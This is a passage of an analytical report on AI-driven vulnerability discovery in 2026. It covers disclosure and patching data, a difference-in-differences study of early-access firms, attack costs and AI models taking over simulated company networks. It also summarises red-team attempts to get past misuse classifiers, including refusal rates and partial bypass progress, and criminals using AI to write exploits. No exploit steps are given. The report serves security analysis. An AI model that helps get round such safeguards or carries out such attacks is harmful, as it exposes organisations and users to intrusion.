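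Chainguard, which sells secured versions of open-source software, reached a similar view from experience. In *The Flood is Coming And The Pipes Were Already Full* (2026), a post carried by The Hacker News, the company wrote that making fixes "was never the bottleneck" and that disclosing them responsibly was. But it had produced about 2,000 patches for more than 40,000 findings, which doesn't obviously support that claim.

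The post's best evidence concerns old versions of software. Chainguard chose about 50 flaws for its first disclosures, and the maintainers had already fixed all of them in the newest versions, sometimes years earlier, but without assigning CVEs. Security scanners therefore didn't report the flaws, and many people kept running the old versions. The maintainers had reasonably moved on, so having a model write patches for them would not have helped.

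### Whom slow fixing hurts

The Reuters article cites the difficulty of fixing flaws as one reason to think that fears of hacking were overstated. This follows only if the same bottleneck slows attackers, but it slows them much less because they can stop at the first exploit that works.

Suppose an attacker's model finds five exploitable flaws in a program, picked at random from all those that ever existed there. If the defenders have fixed half of all such flaws, the chance that at least one of the five still works is 97%. If they have fixed 90%, the chance is 41%, and if they have fixed 99%, it is 5%. Fixing the first half of the flaws therefore gives little protection against this attacker, and most of the protection comes from fixing the rest.

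The real odds are probably better for defenders, because models don't find flaws at random. Duplicate reports from Anthropic's models made up more than a fifth of the ledger in November. Garrity also found 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them, so other people were finding some of the same ones. Evans asked in April whether different models tend to find the same flaws. This is some evidence on that question, but the duplicates came from one company's models.

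The risk to users also depends on where the delay occurs. While a flaw sits in Anthropic's queue, users are about as exposed as they were before it was found, unless an attacker finds it independently or steals the list. Once a patch is released, users who haven't installed it are worse off, because the flaw is now an N-day, a publicly known flaw that attackers can study. Record numbers of patches therefore help organisations that install them quickly but can, for a while, harm those that don't.

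Attackers have also been getting faster. *AI finds plenty of security flaws* (Joos, 2026) reported VulnCheck's finding that the median time from disclosure to the first confirmed attack, among flaws that attackers use, fell from 120 days to 80. Attackers used about 23% of these flaws on or before the day of disclosure, when prompt patching can do little. Taking 30 to 60 days to fix a critical flaw is still normal in many places, according to Bloomberg Opinion. An organisation that takes that long will patch before the typical first attack but after the fastest ones, and it would not have that much time in an emergency like the one over the web language PHP.

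Bloomberg Opinion drew a hopeful conclusion from much the same facts. Many of the flaws had been there for years, so finding and patching them makes everyone safer. Its editors also thought defenders had at least a temporary advantage. This is the best version of the argument for calm, but it depends on the flaws getting patched, and the editors called slow deployment of patches a problem.

Slow repair alone therefore doesn't show how much to fear Mythos. When Reuters published its article, few organisations had the model, so a flaw that went unfixed for a few months was probably not much more likely to be exploited than before. The same delay becomes more dangerous each time a capable model reaches people outside limited-access programmes. If Anthropic was right that rivals would catch up within 6 to 12 months of June, a flaw that takes a year to check and patch, including installing the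 patch, will still be open when rivals have comparable models.

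## What changed at the firms with early access

Anthropic's open-source figures don't cover large companies' products. But those companies usually publish a CVE when they fix a flaw in a product that customers install, so outsiders can see some of what happened after a few of them got access to Mythos.

Epoch AI (2026) counts the high- and critical-severity CVEs published each month by 21 organisations, including Microsoft, Google, Apple and Oracle. The monthly record before Anthropic announced Mythos was about 490. The count reached about 1,550 in June 2026 and about 2,500 in July. These figures are based on when the CVEs were published, not when they were discovered, and they change slightly as people revise severity ratings.

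The rise went well beyond big companies. Epoch AI's *Cyber vulnerabilities* (2026), which covers everyone who issues CVEs, shows 17,004 CVEs in October 2026, four times as many as in October 2025. Because many people were searching harder and using many different models, measuring what access to Mythos added requires a comparison with firms that didn't have it, not just a count.

### Firms with and without the model

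Mosk, a researcher at Queen Mary University of London, made that comparison in November. He overstated what the model tests showed about finding flaws, but his study is the best evidence so far on what early access did in practice.

Mosk's 13 Glasswing firms are Anthropic, its 11 launch partners and IBM, which joined in May. He compared them with 267 Chinese firms, from Huawei and Lenovo to router makers such as Tenda, over the six months before April 2026 and the six months beginning that April. Anthropic had barred Chinese-owned companies from all its models since September 2025, so none of these firms could have joined Glasswing. They had Chinese models, so Mosk was comparing Mythos with weaker AI rather than with no AI.

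He used a second comparison group of 26 large firms outside China, including Oracle, Adobe and Intel. That comparison stops in May because any of these firms may have got Mythos when Anthropic expanded Glasswing in June.

Economists call this method difference-in-differences. Suppose a firm with Mythos disclosed 20 flaws a month before April and 60 a month afterwards, while firms without it went from 10 to 15. The first firm's disclosures tripled, but disclosures at the other firms rose by half without Mythos. If the first firm's disclosures had also risen by half without access, they would have reached 30. The estimated effect of access is therefore a doubling, from 30 to 60.

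The result depends on that assumption. Mosk tested it by pretending that the launch had happened a year earlier, in April 2025, and found no effect, as expected if the assumption holds.

Chinese law requires companies to report flaws to a ministry within two days and forbids researchers to publish details before a fix exists. An unchanged rule would not distort the comparison, but a crackdown after April would have lowered the Chinese numbers and made the Glasswing firms look better. Mosk saw no sign of one. Chinese vendors issued CVEs for about 62 of their own flaws per month after the launch, up from 46. He concedes that no public data could reveal flaws that the authorities kept out of every database.

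He did find a smaller distortion. VulDB, an independent issuer of many CVEs for Chinese products, issued 172 of them in April but only 18 in July. The number recovered in August. The dip had nothing to do with Mythos and probably inflates his estimate a little.

### How many more flaws they disclosed

The Glasswing firms' disclosures rose by about 120% relative to those of the Chinese firms. The Glasswing firms had been disclosing 29 flaws per firm each month, and the estimated increase is about 36 per firm each month.

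Relative to the 26 large firms, the rise was only about 40%. The usual 95% range runs from a slight fall to a doubling, but a second test, designed for small numbers of firms, gave somewhat stronger evidence of a rise.

Much of the difference between 120% and 40% comes from timing. The 40% figure covers only April and May, before the largest increases. Relative to the Chinese firms, the Glasswing firms were about 27% above their February level in April and 68% above it in May. At least one of the 26 firms, Cloudflare, also had Mythos by May. Others may have had it, since Anthropic never named most of the organisations it admitted besides the launch partners. Their access would make the 40% figure too low.

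There are also reasons to think the 120% is too high as a measure of what Mythos did. Mosk's figures for individual firms, rounded here, show how uneven the rise was:

| Firm | Group | Flaws a month, January 2024 to March 2026 | April and May 2026 | June to September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Glasswing | 100 | 178 | 592 |
| Google | Glasswing | 70 | 267 | 671 |
| Apple | Glasswing | 56 | 59 | 129 |
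| Linux Foundation | Glasswing | 9 | 13 | 10 |
| Oracle | Large, non-Chinese | 28 | 67 | 719 |
| Adobe | Large, non-Chinese | 64 | 53 | 144 |
| Intel | Large, non-Chinese | 26 | 13 | 18 |
| TOTOLINK | Chinese | 23 | 72 | 41 |
| Huawei | Chinese | 19 | 16 | 12 |

Oracle, a comparison firm, ended up with more disclosures than any Glasswing firm. It may well have had Mythos by then, but outsiders can't be sure.

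Much of Google's increase came from a different model, its own Gemini. SecurityWeek (2026) reports that Google fixed 1,072 security bugs in two Chrome releases, more than in the previous 23 combined, and credited a harness running Gemini. Microsoft (2026) likewise attributed part of its large May update to its own new scanner, which combines several models that may or may not include Mythos. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI started a partner programme similar to Glasswing on 7 May. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 is out for public use* reports that Anthropic's partners began moving to an upgrade, Mythos 5, in June.

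So the Glasswing firms differed from a Chinese router maker in much more than access to Mythos Preview. Mosk's estimate falls from 120% to about 100% without Google and to about 110% without Microsoft, so no single company accounts for the result. But that check can't detect an advantage that most of the 13 firms shared, such as better tools from other developers or Anthropic's usage credits.

Mosk tested for one such advantage. Chinese firms were also barred from Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February. When he allowed for a separate jump in disclosures starting that month, the estimated effect of Mythos fell to about 63%, and the February jump was nearly as large. This probably understates the effect of Mythos, because the launch partners were already using it in March. In a version that gives more weight to the firms with the most flaws, the Mythos effect barely shrank. Access very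 likely increased disclosures, but the claim in his abstract that they "more than doubled" is less certain than it sounds.

### What the flaws were and who found them

High-impact flaws rose the most, to about two and a half times their previous level relative to Chinese firms, or 23 more per firm each month. Mosk's "high-impact" category is broad because it includes every flaw whose potential damage scores above the median. The number of flaws that an attacker can use over the internet without a password roughly doubled.

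The firms also found flaws that are harder for a model to confirm. A mistake in handling memory often crashes a program, so a model can easily confirm it. A missing permission check, like the one in the clinics' booking program, causes no crash, so a model has to work out who is supposed to see what. Disclosures of such flaws rose about as much as disclosures of other kinds.

The steepest increase was in disclosed flaws found by the firms' own security teams, which rose from about 4 per firm each month before access to 32 afterwards. Mosk regards this as the most direct evidence that the model produced new discoveries, and he is probably right.

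But outsiders also found three times as many flaws in the same firms' products, up from 18 a month to 54. This rise accounts for about 42% of the total increase, compared with 32% for internal teams (the remaining flaws have no known finder). Some of these outsiders worked for other organisations that might have had Mythos. Individuals with no stated employer presumably did not have it, yet the number of flaws they found also tripled, from 11 to 33. Something besides Mythos was clearly helping people find flaws. Google had received more outside reports about Chrome by March than in the whole of 2025, according to Help Net Security's *AI takes on a bigger role in finding Chrome vulnerabilities* (2026).

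Most of the additional flaws found by outsiders came from people who had no credited flaws in 2024. More established researchers seem to have moved to other firms' products. Mosk followed 7,237 of them and estimated that a researcher who had previously worked only on Glasswing firms' code reported 57% fewer flaws there, relative to one who had never worked on it, and about two and a half times as many in other non-Chinese firms' products. This could help companies that never got Mythos, because experts who can't compete with it may search those companies' code instead. But the drop is small, about one flaw per researcher every two years even among those most focused on Glasswing code, and part of it may continue a decline that began in 2025.

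### Repairs did not slow down, as far as anyone can see

If flaws had become easy to find but not to fix, one might expect the Glasswing firms to take longer to fix each one. Mosk looked for this slowdown in two places.

The first was the Zero Day Initiative, a programme that passes researchers' reports to vendors and records when it sent each report and when the vendor shipped a fix. Before the launch, the Glasswing firms typically took about 110 days to ship a fix. Afterwards, they were if anything faster relative to other vendors, and Mosk's estimate rules out a slowdown of more than about 13%, or two weeks. The share of reports fixed within 90 days is a cruder measure and too imprecise to help. It started at 28%, and the range of plausible changes includes a fall to zero.

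The second was the Linux distributions, such as Debian and Ubuntu, which package other people's software and pass on the fixes. They still took a median of one day after publication to ship a fix for a flaw in a Glasswing firm's software. About 83% of such flaws had previously been fixed within 90 days, and Mosk could rule out a drop in that share of more than about 11 percentage points.

The extra disclosures also don't seem to come from a backlog of old reports. A firm reserves a CVE number before publishing a flaw, and the median wait between the two fell from 75 days to 22. But firms may reserve the number only once they have a fix, so a short wait doesn't prove that they fixed the flaw quickly.

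None of this refutes the claim that repair is the bottleneck. A firm normally keeps a flaw private until it has a fix, so repair times measured only among published flaws leave out the flaws still waiting for one. Anthropic's partners found more than 10,000 severe flaws in about the first month, while Mosk's estimate implies only about 470 extra disclosures a month across all 13 firms. Those firms disclosed roughly 8,900 flaws in all from April to September, while the partners who answered Anthropic's survey had found 129,000 by July.

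Those totals cover different organisations, and not every missing flaw still needs fixing. Google's threat researchers pointed out in ITPro's *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* (2026) that cloud companies often fix flaws in their own services without requesting a CVE. Still, there could be a very large hidden backlog. Mosk himself suggests that fixing flaws may become the next constraint. In open-source software, where outsiders can see more of the backlog, only 12% of reported flaws had a known patch by November.

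He also couldn't observe whether anybody installed the fixes. Google (2026) lists restarting Chrome as the last step in repairing a flaw, and many people put that off. A clinic that installs updates twice a year gets little benefit when a vendor repairs flaws in three weeks instead of ten.

### Were the new flaws attacked?

According to Mosk, attackers did not have Mythos but could read every disclosure. He therefore used CISA's and VulnCheck's catalogues of known exploited vulnerabilities (KEV) to examine whether publishing so many more flaws had given attackers more to exploit.

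Before the launch, attackers used about 1.4% of the Glasswing firms' flaws within a month of publication. After the launch, that share fell by about 0.9 percentage points, or roughly two-thirds, relative to the Chinese firms. But the number of flaws attacked did not detectably change. Counting attacks within three months of publication, attackers used about 6.5 of the Glasswing firms' flaws a month both before and after the launch.

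Mosk calls this dilution. If a company discloses 100 flaws one month and 200 the next, and attackers use two each month, the share exploited falls from 2% to 1%, but customers are no safer from the two that attackers use. A researcher at the security firm Tenable told CyberScoop in September that AI was "creating larger haystacks, but it isn't finding more needles".

The same caution applies to zero-days, the flaws that attackers were already using on the day of disclosure. Their share of the firms' flaws fell by about 70%. But firms often discover a zero-day by catching someone using it, while scanning their code mostly finds flaws that nobody is using. More scanning therefore tends to lower the share even if the number of zero-days stays the same. If Mythos were taking zero-days away from attackers, their number should also have fallen, but it stayed at about four a month. Mosk thinks such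 an effect would take longer to appear, since before the launch attackers had already developed most of the zero-days they used in 2026.

He describes the fall in the attacked share as suggestive, not established. There are only 13 Glasswing firms, and one, JPMorganChase, published no CVEs. The result also depends on the comparison group. The fall is statistically clear within one month but not three when compared with the Chinese firms, and within three months but not one when compared with the large non-Chinese firms. The Chinese comparison is especially weak because attackers used only eight of those firms' flaws within three months, and people tend to notice attacks on Chinese products much later.

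Attackers passed up flaws they could probably have used. EPSS, a widely used system for predicting attacks, rated the new disclosures about as dangerous as earlier ones. Researchers also kept publishing demonstration exploits at the usual rate, so the number of Glasswing flaws with public exploit code rose by about two-thirds relative to the large non-Chinese firms. VulnCheck knew of attacks on only two of the 442 CVEs it had traced to Anthropic by November. This fits Hutchins's view that a shortage of exploits was not holding criminals back, at least until the summer.

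Mosk estimates that attacks on the Glasswing firms did not double, but they could have risen or fallen by a moderate amount. His estimates for N-days are less reassuring, with a 95% range from a fall of nearly 80% to almost a tripling. N-days are also where one would expect faster exploit-writing to show up first, because attackers can use a patch to work out where to look.

The attacks also had little time to appear. Mosk's one-month test covers flaws published up to August, and his three-month tests stop with flaws published in May or June, so none of them covers the attacks of October. Google's threat researchers counted 22 zero-days across all vendors in August, twice the monthly average for the year to that point, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says* (2026).

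## Did cost, computing power and skill keep attackers out?

Attackers may have left most of the new flaws unexploited because few attackers could use a model like Mythos Preview. People who said in May that access was limited could have meant any of four barriers: Anthropic chose who used the model, running it took money and a lot of computing power, it worked best in a well-built harness, and the person instructing it might need to understand hacking.

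These barriers weaken for different reasons. Lower prices don't give anyone the skill to hack, and Anthropic's list of approved users didn't affect what other companies released.

When Anthony Grieco of Cisco and Nick Adam of State Street raised the subject in the Reuters article, they meant computing power and the harness. Grieco compared a newcomer to someone who has only ridden a bike getting into a Formula One car. He might get it to go straight, but he wouldn't get the best out of it at first. That comparison also covers skill. But Grieco was explaining what organisations need to get full value from Mythos, and an attacker may need only one working exploit.

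### What a long attack cost

In AISI's test on a simulated company network, Mythos Preview could use up to 100 million tokens per attempt. At list prices of $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, an attempt that used all 100 million would cost between $2,500 (all input) and $12,500 (all output).

Both figures are much too high, because providers charge far less for input a model has already processed (a discount called prompt caching). Most of the input in a long task is of this kind, since the model processes the record of its earlier work again at every step. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a run of 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6. Mythos Preview's list prices were five times as high, so the same run would have cost about $425.

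This estimate assumes that Mythos used the same mix of new text, repeated text and output, and got the same percentage discount. AWS's *Claude Mythos Preview* confirms that the model supported caching. Mythos took over the whole network in 3 of 10 attempts, so each takeover cost about $1,400, including the cost of failed attempts. The newer version succeeded in 6 of 10, which halves the cost per takeover to about $700.

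A cost of $1,400 would hardly deter a gang that expects a $100,000 ransom, but a thief who could get only $1,000 out of a small clinic would lose money. So the price of a model does little to protect large companies but can protect small ones, and each fall in price makes more small companies worth attacking.

Mythos was still making progress when it reached the token limit, so the writer Drew Breunig concluded that defenders must spend more tokens finding exploits than attackers will spend using them. Willison (2026) reported this view in April in *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now*. If Breunig is right, the price of tokens matters less than who is willing to buy more of them. The maker of the booking program has a reason to spend heavily, because one search can lead to a patch for all 500 clinics.

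### How prices fell

On 9 June, nine weeks after announcing Mythos Preview, Anthropic released two versions of a successor, Claude Fable 5 for the public and Claude Mythos 5 for approved users. Both cost $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, 60% less than Mythos Preview. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* lists current prices of $8 and $40. At those prices, the $425 run would cost $136 if nothing else changed.

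Schneier suspected in May that Anthropic lacked the computing power for a general release. The June announcement partly supports him. Computing power was scarce enough to affect how Anthropic sold Fable 5, but not to prevent a general release. Anthropic included the model in its subscriptions only until 22 June, and promised to restore it "when sufficient capacity allows". But customers who paid by the token could use as much as they wanted from the first day.

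Rival models brought costs down much further. AISI estimated that a run of 100 million tokens cost $46 with Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, both Chinese models, but neither got nearly as far through the network as Mythos. In November the testing company Vals tried newer models on its own two simulated company networks, according to Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top*. On 1 December AISI published results from Zero Energy, a much better defended simulated network, where two OpenAI models succeeded every time. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives the costs.

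| Test | Model | Cost per attempt | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI's company network | Mythos Preview | about $425 (estimated above) | 22 of 32 steps on average |
| AISI's company network | GLM-5.2 | $46 | 11 of 32 steps on average |
| Vals' two networks | GPT-6 Sol Daybreak (restricted) | $17 to $46 | 81% of objectives |
| Vals' two networks | DeepSeek (open-weight) | $2 to $3 | 73% of objectives |
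| AISI's Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | $429 (median) | Takeover in all 11 finished runs |
| AISI's Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | $168 (median) | Takeover in all 12 runs |

The three tests differ in difficulty, so costs are directly comparable only within the same test. Even so, GPT-6.2 Astra took over a hardened network for less than half of what each Mythos Preview attempt on a weak network probably cost. Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

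Smaller jobs cost even less. Bloomberg Opinion cited a Microsoft rate of $3.60 and 22 minutes per suspected Linux flaw. At that rate, checking the roughly 31,600 of Anthropic's candidate flaws in open-source software that the outside firms had not reviewed by November would cost about $114,000, which a large company or a successful ransomware gang could easily afford.

### Who could use the strongest models

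Fable 5 widened access far more than the June expansion of Glasswing did, because it is the same underlying model as Mythos 5 and anybody could use it. Fable 5 differed from Mythos 5 in having classifiers, which are separate AI systems that monitor for misuse. When they detect a request about hacking, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead.

Anthropic reported that with the classifiers on, Fable 5 made no progress on its tests of offensive hacking, but nobody in those tests was trying to get past the safeguards. In a separate exercise, outsiders spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a general way around them and did not find one, although AISI made some progress towards one in a short trial. Anthropic conceded that it probably could not rule out such methods completely, and said it aimed to make them slow and costly enough for it to notice. It also keeps records of all use for 30 days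 to help detect attacks.

Anthropic suspended both models soon after their release, when the US government intervened over Mythos 5, and later restored them. Access without the cyber safeguards still requires approval, but Anthropic now grants it to much smaller firms than the original partners. In October it approved DefectDojo, which Anderson runs. The approval requirement has lasted eight months so far, though it has become easier to meet.

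OpenAI was never far behind, which matters more for keeping attackers out. GPT-5.5 came close to Mythos in April, and OpenAI's later models are far stronger than either. In August OpenAI said it could not rule out that its upcoming model, GPT-6 Astra, had reached the "Critical" level in its safety rules. A model reaches that level if it can produce working zero-day exploits for many well-defended critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a goal.

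noze's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 42.4% on ExploitGym, where Mythos Preview had scored 17%. It scored 100% on ExploitBench, but only 39% on a version that OpenAI rebuilt with flaws from the previous three months. The difference suggests that the perfect score exaggerates what the model can do with a flaw it has never met. The security firm Irregular tested it on real software and hardware. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model succeeded on 63% of the easy challenges, up from 14% for its predecessor, and 39% of the hard ones, but on none in the top "Elite" category.

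The company or its testers generally measure such abilities with safeguards off. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) warns that its results do not show what the public versions would do. In a test of attempts to defeat its safeguards, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden hacking requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. About one request in twelve still got through. OpenAI also monitors accounts and sets stricter limits for users it considers risky. It reserves GPT-6 Cyber, announced in November, for selected security customers.

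So since the summer, the public has been able to use models more capable than Mythos Preview. Safeguards, rather than the models' ability, now limit what a criminal can do with them.

### Models that anyone can download

Those safeguards depend on the company running the model itself. Once it publishes the weights, it can no longer monitor users, ban them or withdraw the model. In July AISI reported that safeguards had barely hindered its tests of open-weight models.

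AISI estimated that the best open-weight models trailed the leading closed ones on hacking by four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025. Counting from 7 April, an open-weight model would then match Mythos Preview between August and November. AISI cautioned that the earlier pace might not hold, because Mythos and GPT-5.5 were unusually large jumps.

GLM-5.2, released in June, scored far below Mythos Preview on ExploitBench. Mosk gives the scores as 21.4 and 57.2. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, followed a month later, and the company planned to release its weights by the end of July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gives Kimi K3 a score of 32% and GLM-5.2 a score of 24%, slightly different from Mosk's figure. Kimi K3 did not produce a complete exploit for any of the 41 flaws, while the best American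 models did so for an average of 20.

But Kimi K3 took over AISI's company network in one of ten attempts, only a little over three months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. By then, four publicly released closed models had also done it.

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August. It had trained the model specifically to find flaws by letting it practise in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). In Z.ai's own tests, only Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol did better on ExploitBench. The company at first limited the model to selected security partners, as Anthropic had done with Mythos, but *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai published the weights after two weeks of safety evaluation. Anthropic's partners had a nine-week head start on the public, and the public version came with safeguards.

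Independent tests since then have disagreed about how close the open models are:

- Irregular found that GLM-5.3 could complete 3 of 13 complex attack scenarios at least once, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). This was the best result Irregular had recorded for an open model, but it still trailed the leading ones.
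- Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, an analysis for Epoch AI, found GLM-5.3 level with the best closed models of six or seven months earlier. Counted back from August, that is just before Mythos Preview.
- In the harder of Vals' two November tests, where a model had to use one company's network to reach another's, DeepSeek achieved 21 of 31 objectives and OpenAI's restricted model 27.
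- The security firm A Security hid 14 flaws in each of several web applications. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93% of them per run, more than any of five closed models from Google, xAI and OpenAI, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test*.

Much of the disagreement arises because the tests measure different skills. Open models do best at finding planted flaws in web applications and moving through simulated networks, and worst at building exploits against heavily defended software such as Chrome. They had probably not matched Mythos Preview at building exploits by the time Z.ai released GLM-5.3. That helps browser users more than the clinics, whose booking program is a web application with a simple mistake in it.

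Hardware also limits who can run open models. GLM-5.3, for example, has 320 billion parameters, which fill 320 gigabytes of memory even at one byte each, far more than an ordinary computer has. But anybody can rent suitable machines, and smaller models are improving too. In August, *AI's 'middle class' has gotten dramatically better at hacking* (Johnson, 2026) reported that researchers were increasingly worried about cheaper, more efficient models.

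### How much a good harness adds

A harness can still make a large difference. Semgrep tested how well models find insecure direct object references, the technical name for the flaw in the clinics' booking program. eWeek's *Z.ai's GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI* reports that GLM-5.2 scored 39% on a measure that rewards finding flaws and penalises false alarms. Two setups using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, scored 37% and 28%. Semgrep's purpose-built system scored 53% to 61%.

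Semgrep sells that system, and the comparison changes the model as well as the harness, so it doesn't measure exactly how much the harness contributed. It does support Grieco's point that an organisation with a good harness gets more from AI than one without. Booz Allen Hamilton's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) similarly argues that testing a model by itself understates the danger, because an attacker uses the model with a harness and tools.

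However, a harness is a poor long-term barrier because people can copy software. A contributor to TechRadar's *Mythos enters the chat* pointed out that Claude Code's source code had leaked, and expected others to imitate its often simple methods. Outsiders already have AISLE's nano-analyzer, which runs cheap models across a whole codebase. A Security tested all seven models in the same harness, and the cheapest found the most flaws, at 81 cents per confirmed finding compared with $31.85 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Those figures leave out some steps of a full scan, but the test suggests that a person with a good harness doesn't always need the best model.

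Newer models also need less help from their harness. Anthropic illustrates this with the video game *Pokémon FireRed*. Earlier Claude models struggled with the game even when a harness gave them maps and other aids, but Fable 5 finished it using only pictures of the screen. In the Zero Energy test, OpenAI's models built or repaired the tools they needed as they worked, though a better harness might have improved the results further.

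### Does the user still need to know how to hack?

An unnamed researcher told Reuters in May that Mythos needed less detailed instructions than earlier models. Mosk writes that a user gives a short instruction and gets back a report with a working exploit, but he is an economist summarising Anthropic's account, so his description is not independent evidence.

Zero Energy is better evidence. AISI gave the models a machine with network access but no login details, and asked them to recover a protected form of the administrator's password for the research department's systems. Unlike AISI's earlier networks, this one had no deliberately planted route to the goal. The models had to form theories about the defences, test them and combine what they learned from different systems. AISI had spent five months building the network and expected no model released in 2026 to succeed.

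The user in that test needed to know almost nothing about how to break in. But AISI's staff had switched off the safeguards and given the models a starting point, which a criminal would have to do himself. A mistake in the network's setup also let the models reach internal systems more easily than intended. The network had automatic protection software but no security team watching it. Some Windows protections were off, and the software was missing recent patches. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* quotes AISI as saying that a real attacker would still have to get in and avoid or outpace any defenders.

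Practitioners tend to mention these parts of the job when they say expertise still matters. The TechRadar contributor, who works for an IT services company, agreed that skilled people still had to link the stages of an attack and avoid discovery, but thought the number of steps needing human expertise was "shrinking rapidly". Anderson expected defenders to keep their existing scanners and triage tools because Mythos is too slow to check everything. But he also thought that human threat hunting (searching a network for intruders) "may be doomed".

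The two kinds of evidence can both be right. A beginner can now get a model to find a flaw or work through a weakly defended network, which used to take an expert. None of these tests measured the separate skills of choosing a worthwhile victim, staying hidden from an alert security team and collecting a ransom safely. Help Net Security notes that AISI also did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker.

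### Was the barrier "solved pretty quickly"?

Adam was right about computing power by any reasonable standard. He gave no date, which makes his forecast hard to prove wrong, but the price of a Mythos-class model fell by 60% within three weeks of the Reuters article, and by July an open-weight model could occasionally complete the attack that had made Mythos famous.

The harness remained a barrier for longer. In June, a well-designed harness could still improve results more than a change of model, and specialists probably still have some advantage today. But by December the best models could take over a hardened network without human help, so attackers no longer need to build anything elaborate to get dangerous results. That was about six months after the article, which is still quick compared with the year or more that some organisations take to replace an old system.

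The restrictions that companies place on their models, which his forecast did not cover, have lasted better. A criminal who wants the best hacking model must still get past Anthropic's or OpenAI's safeguards, or wait for an open-weight model to catch up. Peter Haigh, deputy chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said in December that open models would probably match the Astra models at hacking during 2027. He told organisations to treat any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as out of date, and to install patches within hours instead of days.

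## What attackers did between May and December 2026

Nine days before the Reuters article appeared, Google announced the first case it had found of criminals using AI to develop a zero-day exploit. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes a group of prominent criminals who planned to attack many organisations at once through a popular open-source tool for managing computers over the web. Nobody has reported a victim. Google warned the tool's makers, who issued a patch, and it thinks it may have stopped the attack before it began. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), the criminals had also made errors that probably got in their way.

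Google had high confidence that a model helped find the flaw and write the exploit. The exploit script contained an invented severity score and the tidy explanatory notes that models tend to write. This is good evidence that a model wrote the script, but weaker evidence that it found the flaw, because a criminal who already knew about the flaw could have asked a model to write the code. Google also pointed out that the flaw was a mistake in the program's logic, which older automated tools usually miss and models are good at spotting. Google did not think the criminals had used its own model, Gemini. It named no other model, and nothing in its account suggests that they had Mythos.

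The exploit bypassed two-factor authentication, so it was useful only to someone who already had a valid password. These criminals therefore needed both a stolen password and an exploit, whereas Marcus Hutchins had argued that criminals would keep stealing passwords because exploits cost more. A cheap exploit would have made their stolen passwords more valuable.

Government hackers also experimented with AI. Google saw the North Korean group APT45 send thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse known flaws and test exploits for them, work Google thought would be impractical without AI. A suspected Chinese group used AI agents to look for weaknesses at a Japanese technology firm. But the attackers Google watched most often used models as everyone else does, to look things up and solve technical problems.

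### How many flaws attackers used

Monthly disclosures of new flaws more than doubled, from 5,045 in January 2026 to 10,740 in August, but Google saw attackers use only 0.23% of the flaws disclosed in 2026. These figures come from Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026), published on 30 September, as reported in Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026).

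The number of exploited flaws rose in 2026. Google counted 141 in the first eight months, more than the 127 in all of 2025. According to ITPro, the monthly average rose from 10.5 to about 18, while the monthly average for zero-days rose only from 8 to 11. The difference is about 2.5 N-days a month in 2025 and 7 in 2026, nearly three times as many. If exploits have become easier to write, N-days should be the first to increase.

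Greig (2026), in *Google*, reported that Google's researchers thought attackers might be using AI to study patches and turn them into exploits, though the researchers did not claim to have shown this. They also warned that so few flaws are exploited each month that one busy gang or one large batch of patches can change the figures.

One of Google's examples shows that attackers can use flaws that AI finds for defenders. An AI research agent built by the company Hacktron found a serious flaw in BeyondTrust's software for giving staff remote access to computers. One group of attackers was using the flaw within four days of its disclosure, and five more groups joined within a week. They stole data and installed malicious programs. The attackers could read about the flaw instead of having to find it, and Google does not say whether they used AI themselves.

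Garrity (2026) concluded in VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* that the danger was real but modest so far, and that AI's hacking abilities had been "overhyped relative to the evidence available today". In the first half of the year, 495 flaws became known to be exploited, 10% more than in the previous six months, while the number of published CVEs grew by 45%. Attackers used about 200 flaws within a month of publication, roughly the same as in 2024 and 2025. Of 1,061 flaws found with AI's help, attackers had used 14, or 1.3%, close to the rate for flaws in general. Anthropic's findings had led to 126 published CVEs by then, and attackers had used one of them.

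His data end in June, when Fable 5 had been out for only three weeks and no open-weight model came close to Mythos Preview. Google's data include July and August, and August had the most zero-days. A rise in late summer could explain part of the difference between the two datasets, but they also count different things.

### Why the counts differ so much

Flashpoint's *Global Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) adds two more counts for the first half of the year, its own and that of the official KEV catalogue:

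| Who counted | Period in 2026 | Exploited flaws | Compared with flaws disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| VulnCheck | January to June | 495 | 1.4% |
| Flashpoint | January to June | 239 | 1.1% |
| CISA | January to June | 82 | |
| Google | January to August | 141 | 0.23% |

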